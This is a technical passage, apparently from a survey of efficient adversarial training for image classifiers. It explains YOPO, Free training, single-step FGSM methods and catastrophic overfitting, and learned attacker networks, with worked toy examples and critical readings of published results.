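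x₁ = f₀(x₀ + δ, θ₀), and xₜ₊₁ = fₜ(xₜ, θₜ) for the later layers

The loss ℓ depends on the final state x_T. One player chooses the controls to lower it and the other chooses δ to raise it. Pontryagin's maximum principle, a result from optimal control theory, gives conditions that any optimal pair of choices must meet. It uses a second sequence of vectors, the costates, which run backwards through the network:

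p_T = −∇ℓ(x_T), and pₜ = (∂fₜ/∂xₜ)ᵀ pₜ₊₁

By the chain rule, pₜ is minus the gradient of the loss with respect to xₜ, so computing the costates is ordinary backpropagation. Leaving out any penalty on the weights, each layer has a Hamiltonian Hₜ = pₜ₊₁ · fₜ(xₜ, θₜ). At an optimum, the weights of each layer maximise that layer's Hamiltonian, and the perturbation minimises

H₀ = p₁ · f₀(x₀ + δ, θ₀)

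The perturbation δ appears only in the first layer's Hamiltonian. The later layers affect the attack only through p₁, which is a fixed vector in the condition on δ. If the first layer is linear, the condition requires only that no allowed change to δ increases the loss to first order. Local maxima also satisfy this condition, so the principle does not help the attack find the global maximum.

Away from the optimum, p₁ changes whenever δ changes, but YOPO holds it fixed for several attack steps anyway. Let q = −p₁ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the first layer's output. YOPO-m-n repeats the following m times for each minibatch:

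1. Compute q with a full pass at the current δ.
2. Take n attack steps with q fixed, δ ← Π(δ + α · (∂f₀/∂δ)ᵀ q), recomputing only the derivative of the first layer.

YOPO-m-n runs m groups of n perturbation steps, adds up the weight gradients at the perturbations reached at the end of each group, then updates the weights once. Zhang and colleagues count m full passes and mn passes through the first layer. But by their formula, the weight gradient at the last perturbation needs one more full pass, so YOPO-5-3 takes 6 full passes and 15 first-layer passes, compared with 11 full passes for PGD-10.

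"You Only Propagate Once" describes Free training as essentially YOPO-m-1, except that Free training updates the weights at every replay. YOPO delays the update because of momentum, which averages the gradients of successive updates. According to the paper, accumulating momentum over several perturbed versions of the same images causes serious overfitting.

Zhang and colleagues reported that YOPO was about 4 to 5 times as fast as PGD training. On MNIST, YOPO-5-10 took about 250 seconds to reach a level of robustness that took PGD-40 training more than 1,250 seconds. Its final accuracy under a PGD-40 attack was 96.3%, compared with 96.6% for PGD-40 training and only 77.0% for PGD-10 training. On CIFAR-10, with a wide residual network, the results were:

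| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-5 | 89.7% | 43.9% | 1,574 |
| PGD-10 | 87.3% | 47.0% | 2,713 |
| Free, m = 8 | 86.3% | 47.0% | 667 |
| YOPO-3-5 | 87.3% | 43.0% | 299 |
| YOPO-5-3 | 86.7% | 48.0% | 476 |

The attack's reduced computation explains only part of YOPO's speed-up. YOPO-5-3 and PGD-5 need about the same computation per epoch, yet PGD-5 training took more than three times as long, presumably mostly because YOPO ran for fewer epochs. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to YOPO's use of every intermediate perturbation in the weight update. YOPO's lead over Free training is also doubtful. Shafahi and colleagues measured 48.03% for Free training with m = 10 and the same kind of network and batch size, compared with the 47.98% reported for YOPO-5-3.

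Zhang and colleagues also combined YOPO with TRADES, a loss that a later section explains. On a smaller network, training time fell from 633 to 259 minutes, while accuracy rose from 86.1% to 87.8% on clean images and from 44.5% to 46.1% under PGD-20. All these figures are from 2019, before AutoAttack, and the robustness tests used PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack.

### Working with out-of-date gradients

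In Free training, each pass computes the input gradient before the weights are updated, and the next pass applies the resulting δ to the new weights, so δ is slightly out of date. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, call this the stale gradient problem and expect it to be worse with large steps. Suppose the linear classifier has the weights (2, −0.05). A pass at δ = 0 with a learning rate of 1 changes the second weight to +0.011. The attack has set the second coordinate of δ to +0.1, although −0.1 would now reduce the margin by 0.002 more. With a learning rate of 10, the second weight would become 0.559 and the difference in margin would be 0.11.

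Zhu et al.'s FreeLB avoids the problem by keeping the weights fixed during K attack steps, then updating them once with the average of the weight gradients from those steps. This takes K passes per update, so it loses most of the computational saving.

YOPO also keeps the weights fixed during the attack, but its q goes out of date as δ moves. Suppose the first layer computes z = 2δ and the later layers give the loss z − z²/2, which is highest at δ = 0.5. At δ = 0, q is 1, and the gradient with respect to δ is 2. With α = 0.1, every step that uses this q moves δ by 0.2. Three steps reach δ = 0.6 and a loss of 0.480, slightly higher than the 0.477 from recomputing q at each step. Five steps reach δ = 1, where the loss is back to 0.

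Zhu and colleagues point out that when the first layer is linear, as in YOPO's experiments, the n steps per full pass amount to one larger step. The gain over PGD with the same number of full passes may therefore come partly from a better step size. They also object that the theory behind YOPO requires a twice-differentiable loss, which the ReLU networks in the experiments do not have.

Seidman, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020) gave the first convergence proof for YOPO in *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control*. Their proof is for a version that takes the weight gradient at only one perturbation. They bound the error in the attack's gradient by a constant times α(n − 1), which is roughly how far δ can drift while q stays fixed. More full passes always improve their bound on the final error, but more steps with q fixed improve it only up to a point. On MNIST, with m = 5 and m = 10, robust accuracy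 dropped quickly once n was too large. The proof assumes smooth activation functions and a loss that is strongly concave in δ, so it does not cover the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained.

### Why simultaneous descent and ascent can diverge

Free training is a form of simultaneous gradient descent-ascent, in which both players move at once and each responds to the other's previous position. This can fail on a function as simple as f(x, y) = xy. Here x stands for the weights and tries to lower f, y stands for the perturbation and tries to raise it, and the solution is (0, 0). The slope is y in the x direction and x in the y direction, so a step of size 0.1 from (1, 1) leads to (0.9, 1.1). The squared distance from the solution rises from 2 to 2.02. For any step size η and any starting point,

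(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

so every further step moves away from the solution. After 1,000 steps of size 0.1, the distance is about 145 times what it was. Smaller steps only slow this down. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) states the general result that simultaneous updates diverge on unconstrained bilinear games with any finite step size.

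If the update to y instead uses the new x, the step from (1, 1) leads to (0.9, 1.09). The value of x² + y² − ηxy stays constant, so for small steps the pair circles the solution at a bounded distance. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) proves that these alternating updates do not converge, but the average of the points they visit does. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) proves a convergence rate of order 1/T after T steps when the equilibrium is in the interior of the allowed set.

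Adversarial training differs from this game in two ways that limit the danger. First, the perturbation is bounded. If y in the game has to stay between −1 and 1, the simultaneous updates no longer spiral outwards, but x still swings to about 1.1 on either side of 0. Second, the attack in Free training takes steps as large as ε, so it can reverse completely in two passes. If y likewise moves by 1 in the direction given by the sign of its slope, x swings by only 0.2.

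PGD training computes a fresh perturbation for each batch against the current weights. In the toy game, y would then always be 1 or −1, whichever is worse for the current x, and x would come within 0.1 of the solution and stay there. Free training carries its perturbation over from one batch to the next, but the images change, so the weights and any one image's perturbation interact for only m passes at a time. Eight steps of the unbounded game with η = 0.1 increase the distance from the solution by just 4%.

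The carried-over perturbation may even help. *Fast is better than free* (2020) revisits single-step training on the hypothesis that this perturbation is the main reason for Free training's success. Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020) explain in *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* that the hypothesis rests on the perturbation working as a kind of random start.

Theory guarantees convergence only under much stronger conditions. Choudhury (2025) explains in *Next-Generation Iterative Algorithms for Large-Scale Min-Max Optimization* that simultaneous descent-ascent with a suitable constant step size converges at a linear rate if the loss is smooth, strongly convex in one player's variables and strongly concave in the other's. A linear rate means that the error shrinks by a constant factor per step. The method often fails to converge if the loss is only convex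 in one player's variables and concave in the other's, as xy is.

The extragradient method fixes this case by taking a trial step and then using the gradient found there to move from the original point. From (1, 1), the trial step leads to (0.9, 1.1) and the actual step to (0.89, 1.09), which is closer to the solution. The method needs two gradient evaluations per update, which would double the passes in Free training. The past extragradient variant needs only one evaluation per update because it reuses the gradient from the previous trial step. Both methods converge for smooth convex-concave problems, but adversarial training of a neural network generally isn't a problem of this kind.

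## Single-step attacks and catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training attacks each example with one FGSM step, which saves passes without sharing gradients. The method dates from 2014, but researchers dismissed it after multi-step attacks defeated networks trained this way.

### The random start

Wong, Rice and Kolter revived single-step training in *Fast is better than free* by starting the attack at a random point of the allowed set:

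δ = Π( η + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y)) )

Each coordinate of η comes from the uniform distribution between −ε and ε, and Π clips the result as in PGD. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and tested them with PGD-50 and ten random restarts:

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-50 | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from zero, α = 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12.4 |
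| FGSM from the previous batch's perturbation | 86.0% | 42.4% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12.3 |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12.1 |
| PGD-7 | 82.5% | 50.7% | 68.8 |

All these runs used half-precision arithmetic and a cyclic learning rate, which rises and falls once during training. Much of the paper's speed-up comes from these two techniques. Single-step training reached 45% robust accuracy in 6 minutes. The original PGD-7 code took about 83 hours on the same hardware, but PGD-7 with the two techniques took 17 minutes. The paper calls the single-step method as effective as PGD training, although its results show a gap of 4.6 percentage points.

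On small MNIST networks, the two methods produced about equally robust models. A solver that computes robust accuracy exactly found 96.8% for single-step training and 96.7% for PGD training at ε = 0.1, so a weak test attack cannot explain the similarity.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Two of the networks in the table ended with no robustness. In such runs, robustness to PGD rises for several epochs and then disappears within an epoch or two, even on the training images. *Fast is better than free* named this catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded it in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never exceeded the loss under FGSM by more than 5%.

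A single coordinate with ε = 1 can illustrate catastrophic overfitting. Suppose the loss early in training is 0.5 + 0.15δ. FGSM steps from 0 to δ = 1 and finds the maximum, 0.65. Later the loss becomes 0.5 + 0.4 sin(πδ). The slope at 0 is still positive, so FGSM again steps to δ = 1, but the loss there is now 0.5, the same as on the clean input. PGD with steps of 0.25 stops at δ = 0.5, where the loss is 0.9 and the model's answer is wrong. Training on the FGSM point lowered the loss at that point but left a peak between it and the clean input.

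Measurements on real networks show the same pattern. *SORA* applied FGSM steps of different lengths to a collapsed network trained with ε = 8/255. Accuracy dropped sharply for steps of 2/255 but stayed high for steps of 6/255. The paper calls this epsilon overfitting, because the network has fitted particular perturbation lengths.

The simplest remedy is to run PGD on a small batch of training images after each epoch and stop training when accuracy against PGD drops. With this early stopping, the zero-start network in the table reached 38.9% robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy was only 71.1% because training had to stop so early.

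### Why the random start helps

*Fast is better than free* attributed the benefit of random initialization to more varied perturbations. FGSM from zero moves each coordinate by exactly ε (unless its gradient is zero), so the network never trains on smaller changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by moving every PGD-10 perturbation to a corner of the allowed set during training. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD-10 training, so the network did not need to be trained on points inside the set.

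Their own explanation was that a random start followed by clipping shortens the perturbation, and that FGSM's linear approximation is more accurate over short distances. With α = 1.25ε, their formula gives a root-mean-square change of about 0.89ε per coordinate, or 7/255 when ε is 8/255. They therefore trained with plain FGSM and a step of 7/255. With early stopping, this network reached 45.4%, compared with 45.6% for the random start and 36.4% for plain FGSM with the full step.

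With a random start, catastrophic overfitting still occurs, but at a larger ε. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments on CIFAR-10, the random start raised the largest workable ε from 6/255 to 9/255, and robust accuracy was 0% at 10/255. Free training and PGD-2 also collapsed, at somewhat larger ε. On ImageNet, though, even plain FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255.

### Penalising misaligned gradients

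FGSM finds the worst perturbation if the input gradient is constant throughout the allowed set. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how close the gradient is to constant by taking the cosine between its values at x and at a random nearby point. When catastrophic overfitting occurred in their network, this cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. The same happened in a network with one convolutional layer and only four filters, where one filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified small noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71.

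Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the FGSM training loss:

λ · E[ 1 − cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) ) ]

Here η is uniform noise between −ε and ε, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Minimising the penalty requires differentiating a gradient, so training takes about three times as long as with plain FGSM. GradAlign prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 at every ε up to 16/255, and in further tests at 24/255 and 32/255. However, *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GradAlign collapsed in all three runs at 16/255, so its success seems to depend on the training settings.

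### Larger noise without clipping

de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, got similar robustness to GradAlign's without the penalty. Their method, N-FGSM, adds noise to the image and takes a full FGSM step from there:

x′ = x + η + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y))

The noise is uniform between −2ε and 2ε, α equals ε, and the method does not clip the result to the allowed set, so a coordinate can move by as much as 3ε. Clipping would undo much of the attack. With ε = 8, for example, a coordinate with noise of +12 would clip to +8 with or without an FGSM step of +8. In the sine example, a start at −0.4 leads to δ = 0.6 and a loss of 0.88, so training accounts for the peak that plain FGSM steps over.

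N-FGSM is hard to reconcile with the idea that short perturbations are the key to avoiding catastrophic overfitting. If the noise and the step direction are independent, its root-mean-square change per coordinate is about 1.5ε, which is larger than plain FGSM's, yet N-FGSM did not collapse in these tests. de Jorge and colleagues suggest that strong noise smooths the loss surface, as GradAlign does explicitly. N-FGSM matched or exceeded GradAlign's robustness and took about a third as long.

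### Starting from earlier perturbations

FGSM-PGI takes its starting point from the perturbations that earlier training steps produced for the same image. Zhao and colleagues describe a version called FGSM-MEP, which builds the start δ₀ from a momentum average over previous epochs. After the FGSM step to δ, it adds the penalty

β‖f(x + δ) − f(x + δ₀)‖²

where f gives the network's output. The penalty discourages the output from changing sharply between the old perturbation and the new one.

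Storing a perturbation for every training image takes memory, which *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) gives as a reason to prefer a random start. At four bytes per value, the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 need about 0.6 gigabytes, while a million ImageNet images of 224 × 224 pixels need about 600 gigabytes. Training with stored perturbations can also collapse at large ε, as FGSM-MEP did in all three runs by Zhao and colleagues at 16/255.

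### Abnormal examples and adaptive steps

A single-step attack can lower the loss instead of raising it, producing an abnormal adversarial example, for which L(θ, x + δ, y) < L(θ, x, y). In the sine example, this would happen if the loss at δ = 1 were slightly below 0.5. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) links such examples to the start of the collapse. Training on them further distorts the decision boundary, which produces more of them. Abnormal adversarial examples regularisation (AAER) adds a term to the training loss to suppress them.

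*SORA* instead shortens the attack step when the loss curves. Let g be the input gradient at the start, p its sign vector and g′ the gradient after a trial step of size α along p. The slope along p is ‖g‖₁ at the start and p·g′ at the end, so r = p·g′/‖g‖₁ is the share of the slope that remains. If the loss is quadratic along this line, its peak lies at

α* = α/(1 − r)

In the sine example, the slope at δ = 1 is the negative of the slope at δ = 0, so r = −1 and α* = 0.5, which happens to be exactly where the peak is.

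The algorithm averages r over recent batches and uses the average for the next batch. It needs no extra pass, because the weight update already backpropagates through the attacked input. SORA also replaces the numerator with a constant, 0.02, limits α* to 2ε, and draws a separate step size between 0 and α* for each coordinate. At ε = 8/255, the limit applies whenever r exceeds about 0.68. On CIFAR-10, α* stayed at the limit almost throughout training, so the second-order rule did little there beyond setting a large maximum step size.

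SORA's adaptive step size mattered more on PathMNIST, a set of medical images. Without it, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45.6% to 17.2%. Under AutoAttack, SORA reached 35.5% accuracy, while N-FGSM and AAER both reached 1.9%. The rival methods were at a disadvantage because they used settings published for other datasets, but the SORA paper also reports a search for better settings, which found none that worked on PathMNIST without a large loss elsewhere.

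### The weight-drift study

These remedies change the attack or the loss. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, examined how the weights move during training. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. In a second run with a checkpoint every 25 batches, the fall took about 75 batches.

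Pan also saved two sets of weights every 100 batches: the current weights w and their exponential moving average w̄, which each update changes by

w̄ ← 0.9995 w̄ + 0.0005 w

In the 100 batches around the collapse, the current weights' accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while their clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights' accuracy under PGD-10 stayed at 44–46% throughout. Pan had to recompute the batch normalisation statistics for the averaged weights, which otherwise performed no better than chance.

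The average is stable partly because it lags behind the current weights, since the newest 100 updates contribute only about 5% of it. But this delay does not explain all of its stability. Pan also examined 11 CIFAR-10 runs from a public benchmark in which the current weights had collapsed. The average collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four of them and never collapsed in the other seven, although training lasted 100 epochs. On CIFAR-100, the average eventually collapsed in all nine runs that allowed the comparison.

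Next, Pan measured the training loss and the robustness along the straight line between the two sets of weights,

w(s) = w̄ + s(w − w̄), for s from 0 to 1

and recomputed the FGSM attack at each point. For twelve pairs of checkpoints, six from before the collapse and six from after it, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along the entire line. On the six lines from after the collapse, accuracy under PGD-10 was 69–77% lower at the current weights than at the average. If the average has an accuracy of 45%, that leaves 10–14%. Most of the fall came in the last part of the line, beyond s of about 0.6 to 0.8.

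Pan concludes that the training loss barely changes in the direction that destroys robustness, so gradient noise can move the weights that way, and nothing corrects the drift. Averaging over time would cancel much of this noise.

The 7.5% figure may understate how much the loss changes. The protocol uses label smoothing of 0.4, which sets the target probability of the correct class to 0.64 and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine. Cross-entropy with these targets cannot fall below 1.44, and assigning equal probability to all ten classes gives 2.30. If Pan's measurements include the smoothing, a 7.5% change from a loss of 1.8 covers about 16% of the range between those values.

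The mathematical argument for averaging is also weaker than the measurements. Pan assumes that the drift is stationary, which would make its average shrink over time, but also that the drift grows like a random walk. The average of a random walk grows too, and its variance is about a third of the walk's.

### Resetting the weights to their average

Pan's remedy is to replace the current weights with the averaged ones when robustness drops. After each epoch, the algorithm measures accuracy under PGD-10 on 1,000 validation images. If accuracy is more than 8 percentage points below the best value so far, the algorithm sets w to w̄ and continues training. It allows at most five resets, at least three epochs apart. Pan chose 8 points because accuracy never dipped by more than 6.5 points in healthy runs, but dipped by at least 9.6 in the first bad epoch of each observed collapse.

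The reset sits on top of a new single-step method with the loss

CE(z_c, y) + (γ/B)‖Z_c − Z_a‖_* + m‖z_c − z_a‖²

Here z_c and z_a are the network's scores for a clean image and its attacked version, and Z_c and Z_a contain these scores for a batch of B images. The nuclear norm ‖·‖_* is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Both penalties keep the clean and attacked scores close, and γ and m set their strength. A run took 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7–0.8 hours for the strongest two-pass methods and about 2 hours for PGD training.

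Robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with the other methods' results taken from the FastAT Benchmark that a later section covers, was as follows:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Pan's method with resets | 50.45% | 27.15% |
| Best earlier single-step method | 50.10% | 26.64% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% |

The reset directly explains few of the results in this table. It never occurred on CIFAR-100, so 27.15% is the score of the underlying method, and it occurred in only one of the four CIFAR-10 runs. Without the reset rule, two of four runs collapsed to about 7.5%. Pan notes that small changes to the code alter which runs collapse, so the three that needed no reset may have avoided collapse by chance. Even no collapse in four runs is compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%.

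The best evidence for the reset comes from the only run that needed it. With a threshold of 8 points, that run finished at 50.61%. With a threshold of 10, the reset happened one epoch later, after the average had already deteriorated, and the run finished at 7.94%. A reset scheduled for epoch 18, without any measurement, also worked, and the run finished at 49.99%.

The reset fails for plain FGSM training. Runs with resets ended at 38.3% under AutoAttack, close to the benchmark's 37.3% without them, and when the number of resets was not capped, there were 68 in 100 epochs. Yet the averaged weights that kept 44–46% under PGD-10 came from plain FGSM runs. Pan argues that plain FGSM pushes the weights steadily in one direction, which eventually moves the average too, and that the two penalties in the new loss remove this push.

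The rule also depends on the validation images. One collapsed run kept 59% accuracy on them under PGD-10 while its test accuracy under PGD-50 fell to 26%, so the rule would have missed the collapse. Pan, the study's only author, also co-wrote the benchmark. Pan chose the penalty strengths through small searches on each dataset and reports the search results as AutoAttack accuracy, so leads of half a point or less may partly reflect tuning.

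### Which explanation fits the observations

Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network give a particular output. They argue that FGSM perturbations for images of the same class come to share a pattern like this, and the network learns to predict the label from it. This would explain why FGSM accuracy rises so much. To test the idea, they added a training loss term that discourages shared patterns within a class. At ε = 16/255 on CIFAR-10, final accuracy under PGD-50 rose from 0% to 21.0%. They also found unusually large weights in collapsed networks, and penalising these gave 22.7%.

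One of their measurements fits this account poorly. After the collapse, perturbations for different classes overlapped almost completely, but a pattern that reveals the class should make them easier to tell apart. The success of the penalties doesn't confirm the account either, because noise and gradient penalties also prevent the collapse.

Every explanation of catastrophic overfitting predicts misaligned gradients after the collapse, so the order of events is more useful for telling the explanations apart. In a plain FGSM run, *SORA* found that gradient alignment began to fall about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated, and that the share of abnormal examples changed later. Pan saw the FGSM and PGD directions diverge over 200–300 batches before robustness fell. Local non-linearity therefore seems to come before abnormal examples, which may then make it worse. The order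 of events does not explain what makes the loss non-linear.

The accounts differ most clearly on whether the collapse helps the network lower its training loss. If the network learns a shortcut that defeats FGSM, the loss should fall. Pan found almost no change, which supports the drift account, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw accuracy under FGSM double. The failed resets also suggest that plain FGSM training favours the collapsed state, since the weights keep returning to it after being reset to a robust average. Unbiased drift fits Pan's new method better than it fits the original problem.

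The location of the damage is harder to interpret. When Pan reset the layers that had changed most to their pre-collapse state, validation accuracy under PGD-10 rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. This counts against a backdoor confined to a few layers, but large weights scattered through the whole network could still form one. Zhao and colleagues also worked at twice the perturbation size. Their repair results fit Pan's finding that no barrier in the training loss separates the collapsed state from the earlier one. In all three of their runs, one epoch of ordinary training on clean images returned collapsed networks to stable single-step training, although they warn that the collapse tends to recur.

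## Attacks produced by a second neural network

PGD and FGSM solve a new maximisation problem for every image. The alternative is to train a second network, g, to output the perturbation. This spreads the cost of the search over the whole training set, which researchers call amortisation. The attacker network has its own weights φ, and training looks for one good φ instead of a separate δ for each image:

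max over φ of E[ L(θ, x + g(x, y; φ), y) ]

The last layer can keep the output inside the allowed set by applying tanh, whose values lie between −1 and 1, and multiplying the result by ε. A later section covers language models that write attacks as text.

Like any approximate attack, the network with the best φ gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. The bound is exact only if the network can represent a worst perturbation for every input and training finds the weights that produce these perturbations. It is loose when the network is too small, lacks information it needs, or has not yet adapted to the latest change to the classifier.

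The linear classifier from the earlier sections, with w = (2, −1) and ε = 0.1, shows the effect of leaving information out of the attacker's input. Suppose the data are x = (1, 0.5) with label +1 and x = (−1, −0.5) with label −1. Both examples have a margin of 1.5 and a loss of 0.201. The worst perturbations are (−0.1, 0.1) for the first and (0.1, −0.1) for the second, and they raise the average loss to 0.263. An attacker that must output the same perturbation for every input can raise the average loss to at most 0.208, because a perturbation that increases the loss on one example decreases it on the other. If the attacker also receives the label y, it can output y · (−0.1, 0.1) and reach 0.263.

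If a weight update then changes w to (2, 0.5), the worst perturbation for the first example becomes (−0.1, −0.1), which lowers the margin by 0.25. Until training changes φ, the attacker still outputs (−0.1, 0.1), which lowers the margin by only 0.15. An attacker that receives the input gradient can adapt without retraining. For example, the fixed rule δ = 0.1 · tanh(20 × gradient) gives almost exactly (−0.1, 0.1) for the old weights and about (−0.1, −0.07) for the new ones. The second perturbation lowers the margin by 0.24.

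### Attackers with and without the gradient

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*, compared three convolutional attackers. The naive attacker receives only the image. The gradient attacker receives the image and the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to it. The two-step attacker applies the gradient attacker twice with the same weights and recomputes the gradient in between. With the gradient attacker, each update works as follows:

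1. Run the classifier forward and backward on the clean image to get the input gradient.
2. Feed the image and the gradient to the attacker, which outputs δ.
3. Run the classifier forward and backward at x + δ. Move the classifier's weights θ to lower the loss and the attacker's weights φ to raise it.

The procedure resembles training a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces artificial data and a second network is trained to distinguish it from real data. But the attacker starts from a training example and changes it so that the classifier gets it wrong, whereas a GAN's generator turns random noise into something that looks like a training example. The gradient attacker also receives the gradient, which carries information about the classifier's current weights, so it acts as an optimisation algorithm. Jiang and colleagues still borrowed a technique from GAN training,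 separate learning rates for the two networks, to keep training stable. The attacker is not part of the finished classifier.

The naive attacker failed completely. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.031, the resulting classifier had a clean accuracy of 94.5% and an accuracy of 0.01% under PGD-20. Jiang and colleagues also describe this attacker's training as severely unstable. With the gradient attacker, accuracy under PGD-20 was 51.2%, and with the two-step attacker it was 54.3%. They compared these results with 47.0% for PGD training, a figure that they took from Mądry and colleagues instead of training the network themselves. On CIFAR-100 they trained the PGD baseline too, which makes the comparison fairer:

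| Training on CIFAR-100 | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | Carlini-Wagner | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 62.7% | 23.8% | 22.1% | 26.0% | 1,355 |
| Gradient attacker | 62.2% | 28.7% | 26.7% | 29.7% | 623 |
| Two-step attacker | 61.0% | 31.0% | 29.8% | 32.3% | 825 |

The gradient attacker more than halved the training time compared with PGD-10, but it was not fast compared with the single-step methods of the previous section. An epoch of ordinary training took 107 seconds, so FGSM training, which needs two classifier passes, would take about 214 seconds per epoch. Running and training the attacker network probably accounts for most of the gradient attacker's additional time.

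It is less clear why the classifiers became more robust than with PGD training. Jiang and colleagues credit the strength of the learned attacks. The CIFAR-10 classifier trained with the gradient attacker had an accuracy of 49.7% under that attacker, compared with 51.2% under PGD-20 and 47.7% under PGD-100. The classifier trained with the two-step attacker had an accuracy of 52.7% under its own attacker and 52.1% under PGD-100. Attackers that need only one or two gradients were thus nearly as strong as 100 steps of PGD, but the comparison covers only the classifiers they were trained with.

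Jiang and colleagues also checked for gradient masking. Longer PGD attacks did more damage, attacks transferred from other networks did less, and accuracy stayed above 82% under 100,000 random perturbations per image. These checks exclude the crudest kinds of masking. But measured robustness can depend heavily on the test, as their results with a smaller attacker show. This attacker shrinks the image internally to save time. The CIFAR-10 classifier trained with this smaller gradient attacker had 53.0% accuracy under PGD-20 and 42.7% under the Carlini-Wagner attack. For the classifier trained with the larger attacker, Carlini-Wagner was weaker than PGD-20. The smaller network also made training less stable, and its two-step version reduced clean accuracy to 75.4%.

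### Penalising sensitivity to the attacker

Hamm and Mehra (2017), in *Machine vs Machine*, had earlier trained classifiers against an attack network that did not take gradients as input. They first showed that a classifier retrained only against the latest attack can fail against both new attacks and earlier ones. On MNIST, they generated FGSM examples against the current classifier and retrained it on an equal mix of these and clean images, repeating this for 80 rounds. The paper scales pixel values from −1 to 1, so its perturbation limits are halved here to match the usual scale from 0 to 1. At a limit of 0.15, the first retrained classifier misclassified 1.5% of examples from the first round's attack and 89.2% from a new FGSM attack. The classifier from round 80 had an error rate of 2.1% on the newest attack in the sequence but 35.2% on the attack from round 1, which earlier classifiers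 had learned to resist.

Their remedy accounts for the attacker's next move. Let f(θ, φ) be the average loss of the classifier when the attack network perturbs its inputs. If the attacker takes a small gradient step of size σ, f rises by about σ‖∇φ f‖². A classifier for which this gradient is large may have a low loss now and a much higher one after the next attacker update. Hamm and Mehra therefore update the classifier to lower

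f(θ, φ) + (γ/2) ‖∇φ f(θ, φ)‖²

while the attacker continues to raise f by ordinary gradient steps. They set γ to 1.

The function f(x, y) = xy from the section on shared gradients shows how this can stabilise training. Without a penalty, simultaneous steps move away from the solution. The gradient with respect to y is x, so with γ = 1 the penalty is x²/2. A step of size 0.1 from (1, 1) then leads to (0.8, 1.1), which lowers the squared distance to the solution from 2 to 1.85. Later steps spiral inwards, and the distance shrinks by about 5% per step on average.

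On MNIST, the attack network had three hidden layers of 300 units and received the image and its label. Hamm and Mehra tested each defence with FGSM and with an attack network trained against that particular classifier. One of the defences used FGSM during training, with a penalty on the input gradient in place of the penalty on ∇φ f. The table gives the error rates, so higher numbers mean less robustness:

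| Classifier | Test attack | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.15 | ε = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | FGSM | 44.6% | 93.3% | 98.3% | 98.5% |
| Ordinary training | Attack network | 69.7% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| FGSM with penalty | FGSM | 2.5% | 8.5% | 14.4% | 22.1% |
| FGSM with penalty | Attack network | 49.8% | 95.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Attack network, no penalty | FGSM | 4.8% | 9.6% | 15.8% | 33.4% |
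| Attack network, no penalty | Attack network | 1.0% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 89.7% |
| Attack network with penalty | FGSM | 5.8% | 10.9% | 11.6% | 7.9% |
| Attack network with penalty | Attack network | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 36.4% |

The FGSM defence offered little protection against attack networks. The FGSM figures for this defence are the worst results over several FGSM attacks, including ones made for other classifiers. At ε = 0.15, FGSM examples made for the defended classifier itself caused an error rate of only 3.6%. The contrast with the 100% error rate under the attack network is what gradient masking would produce.

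Training against attack networks also gave considerable protection against FGSM, and Hamm and Mehra infer that the network attacks partly include the gradient attacks. But the table also gives a direct example of a loose lower bound. At ε = 0.05, the newly trained attack network caused an error rate of only 1.0% on the classifiers that had trained against attack networks, while FGSM caused 4.8% and 5.8%, so the network missed errors that a single gradient step could find. The penalty made little difference at the two smaller limits, but at ε = 0.20 it reduced the error under the attack network from 89.7% to 36.4%.

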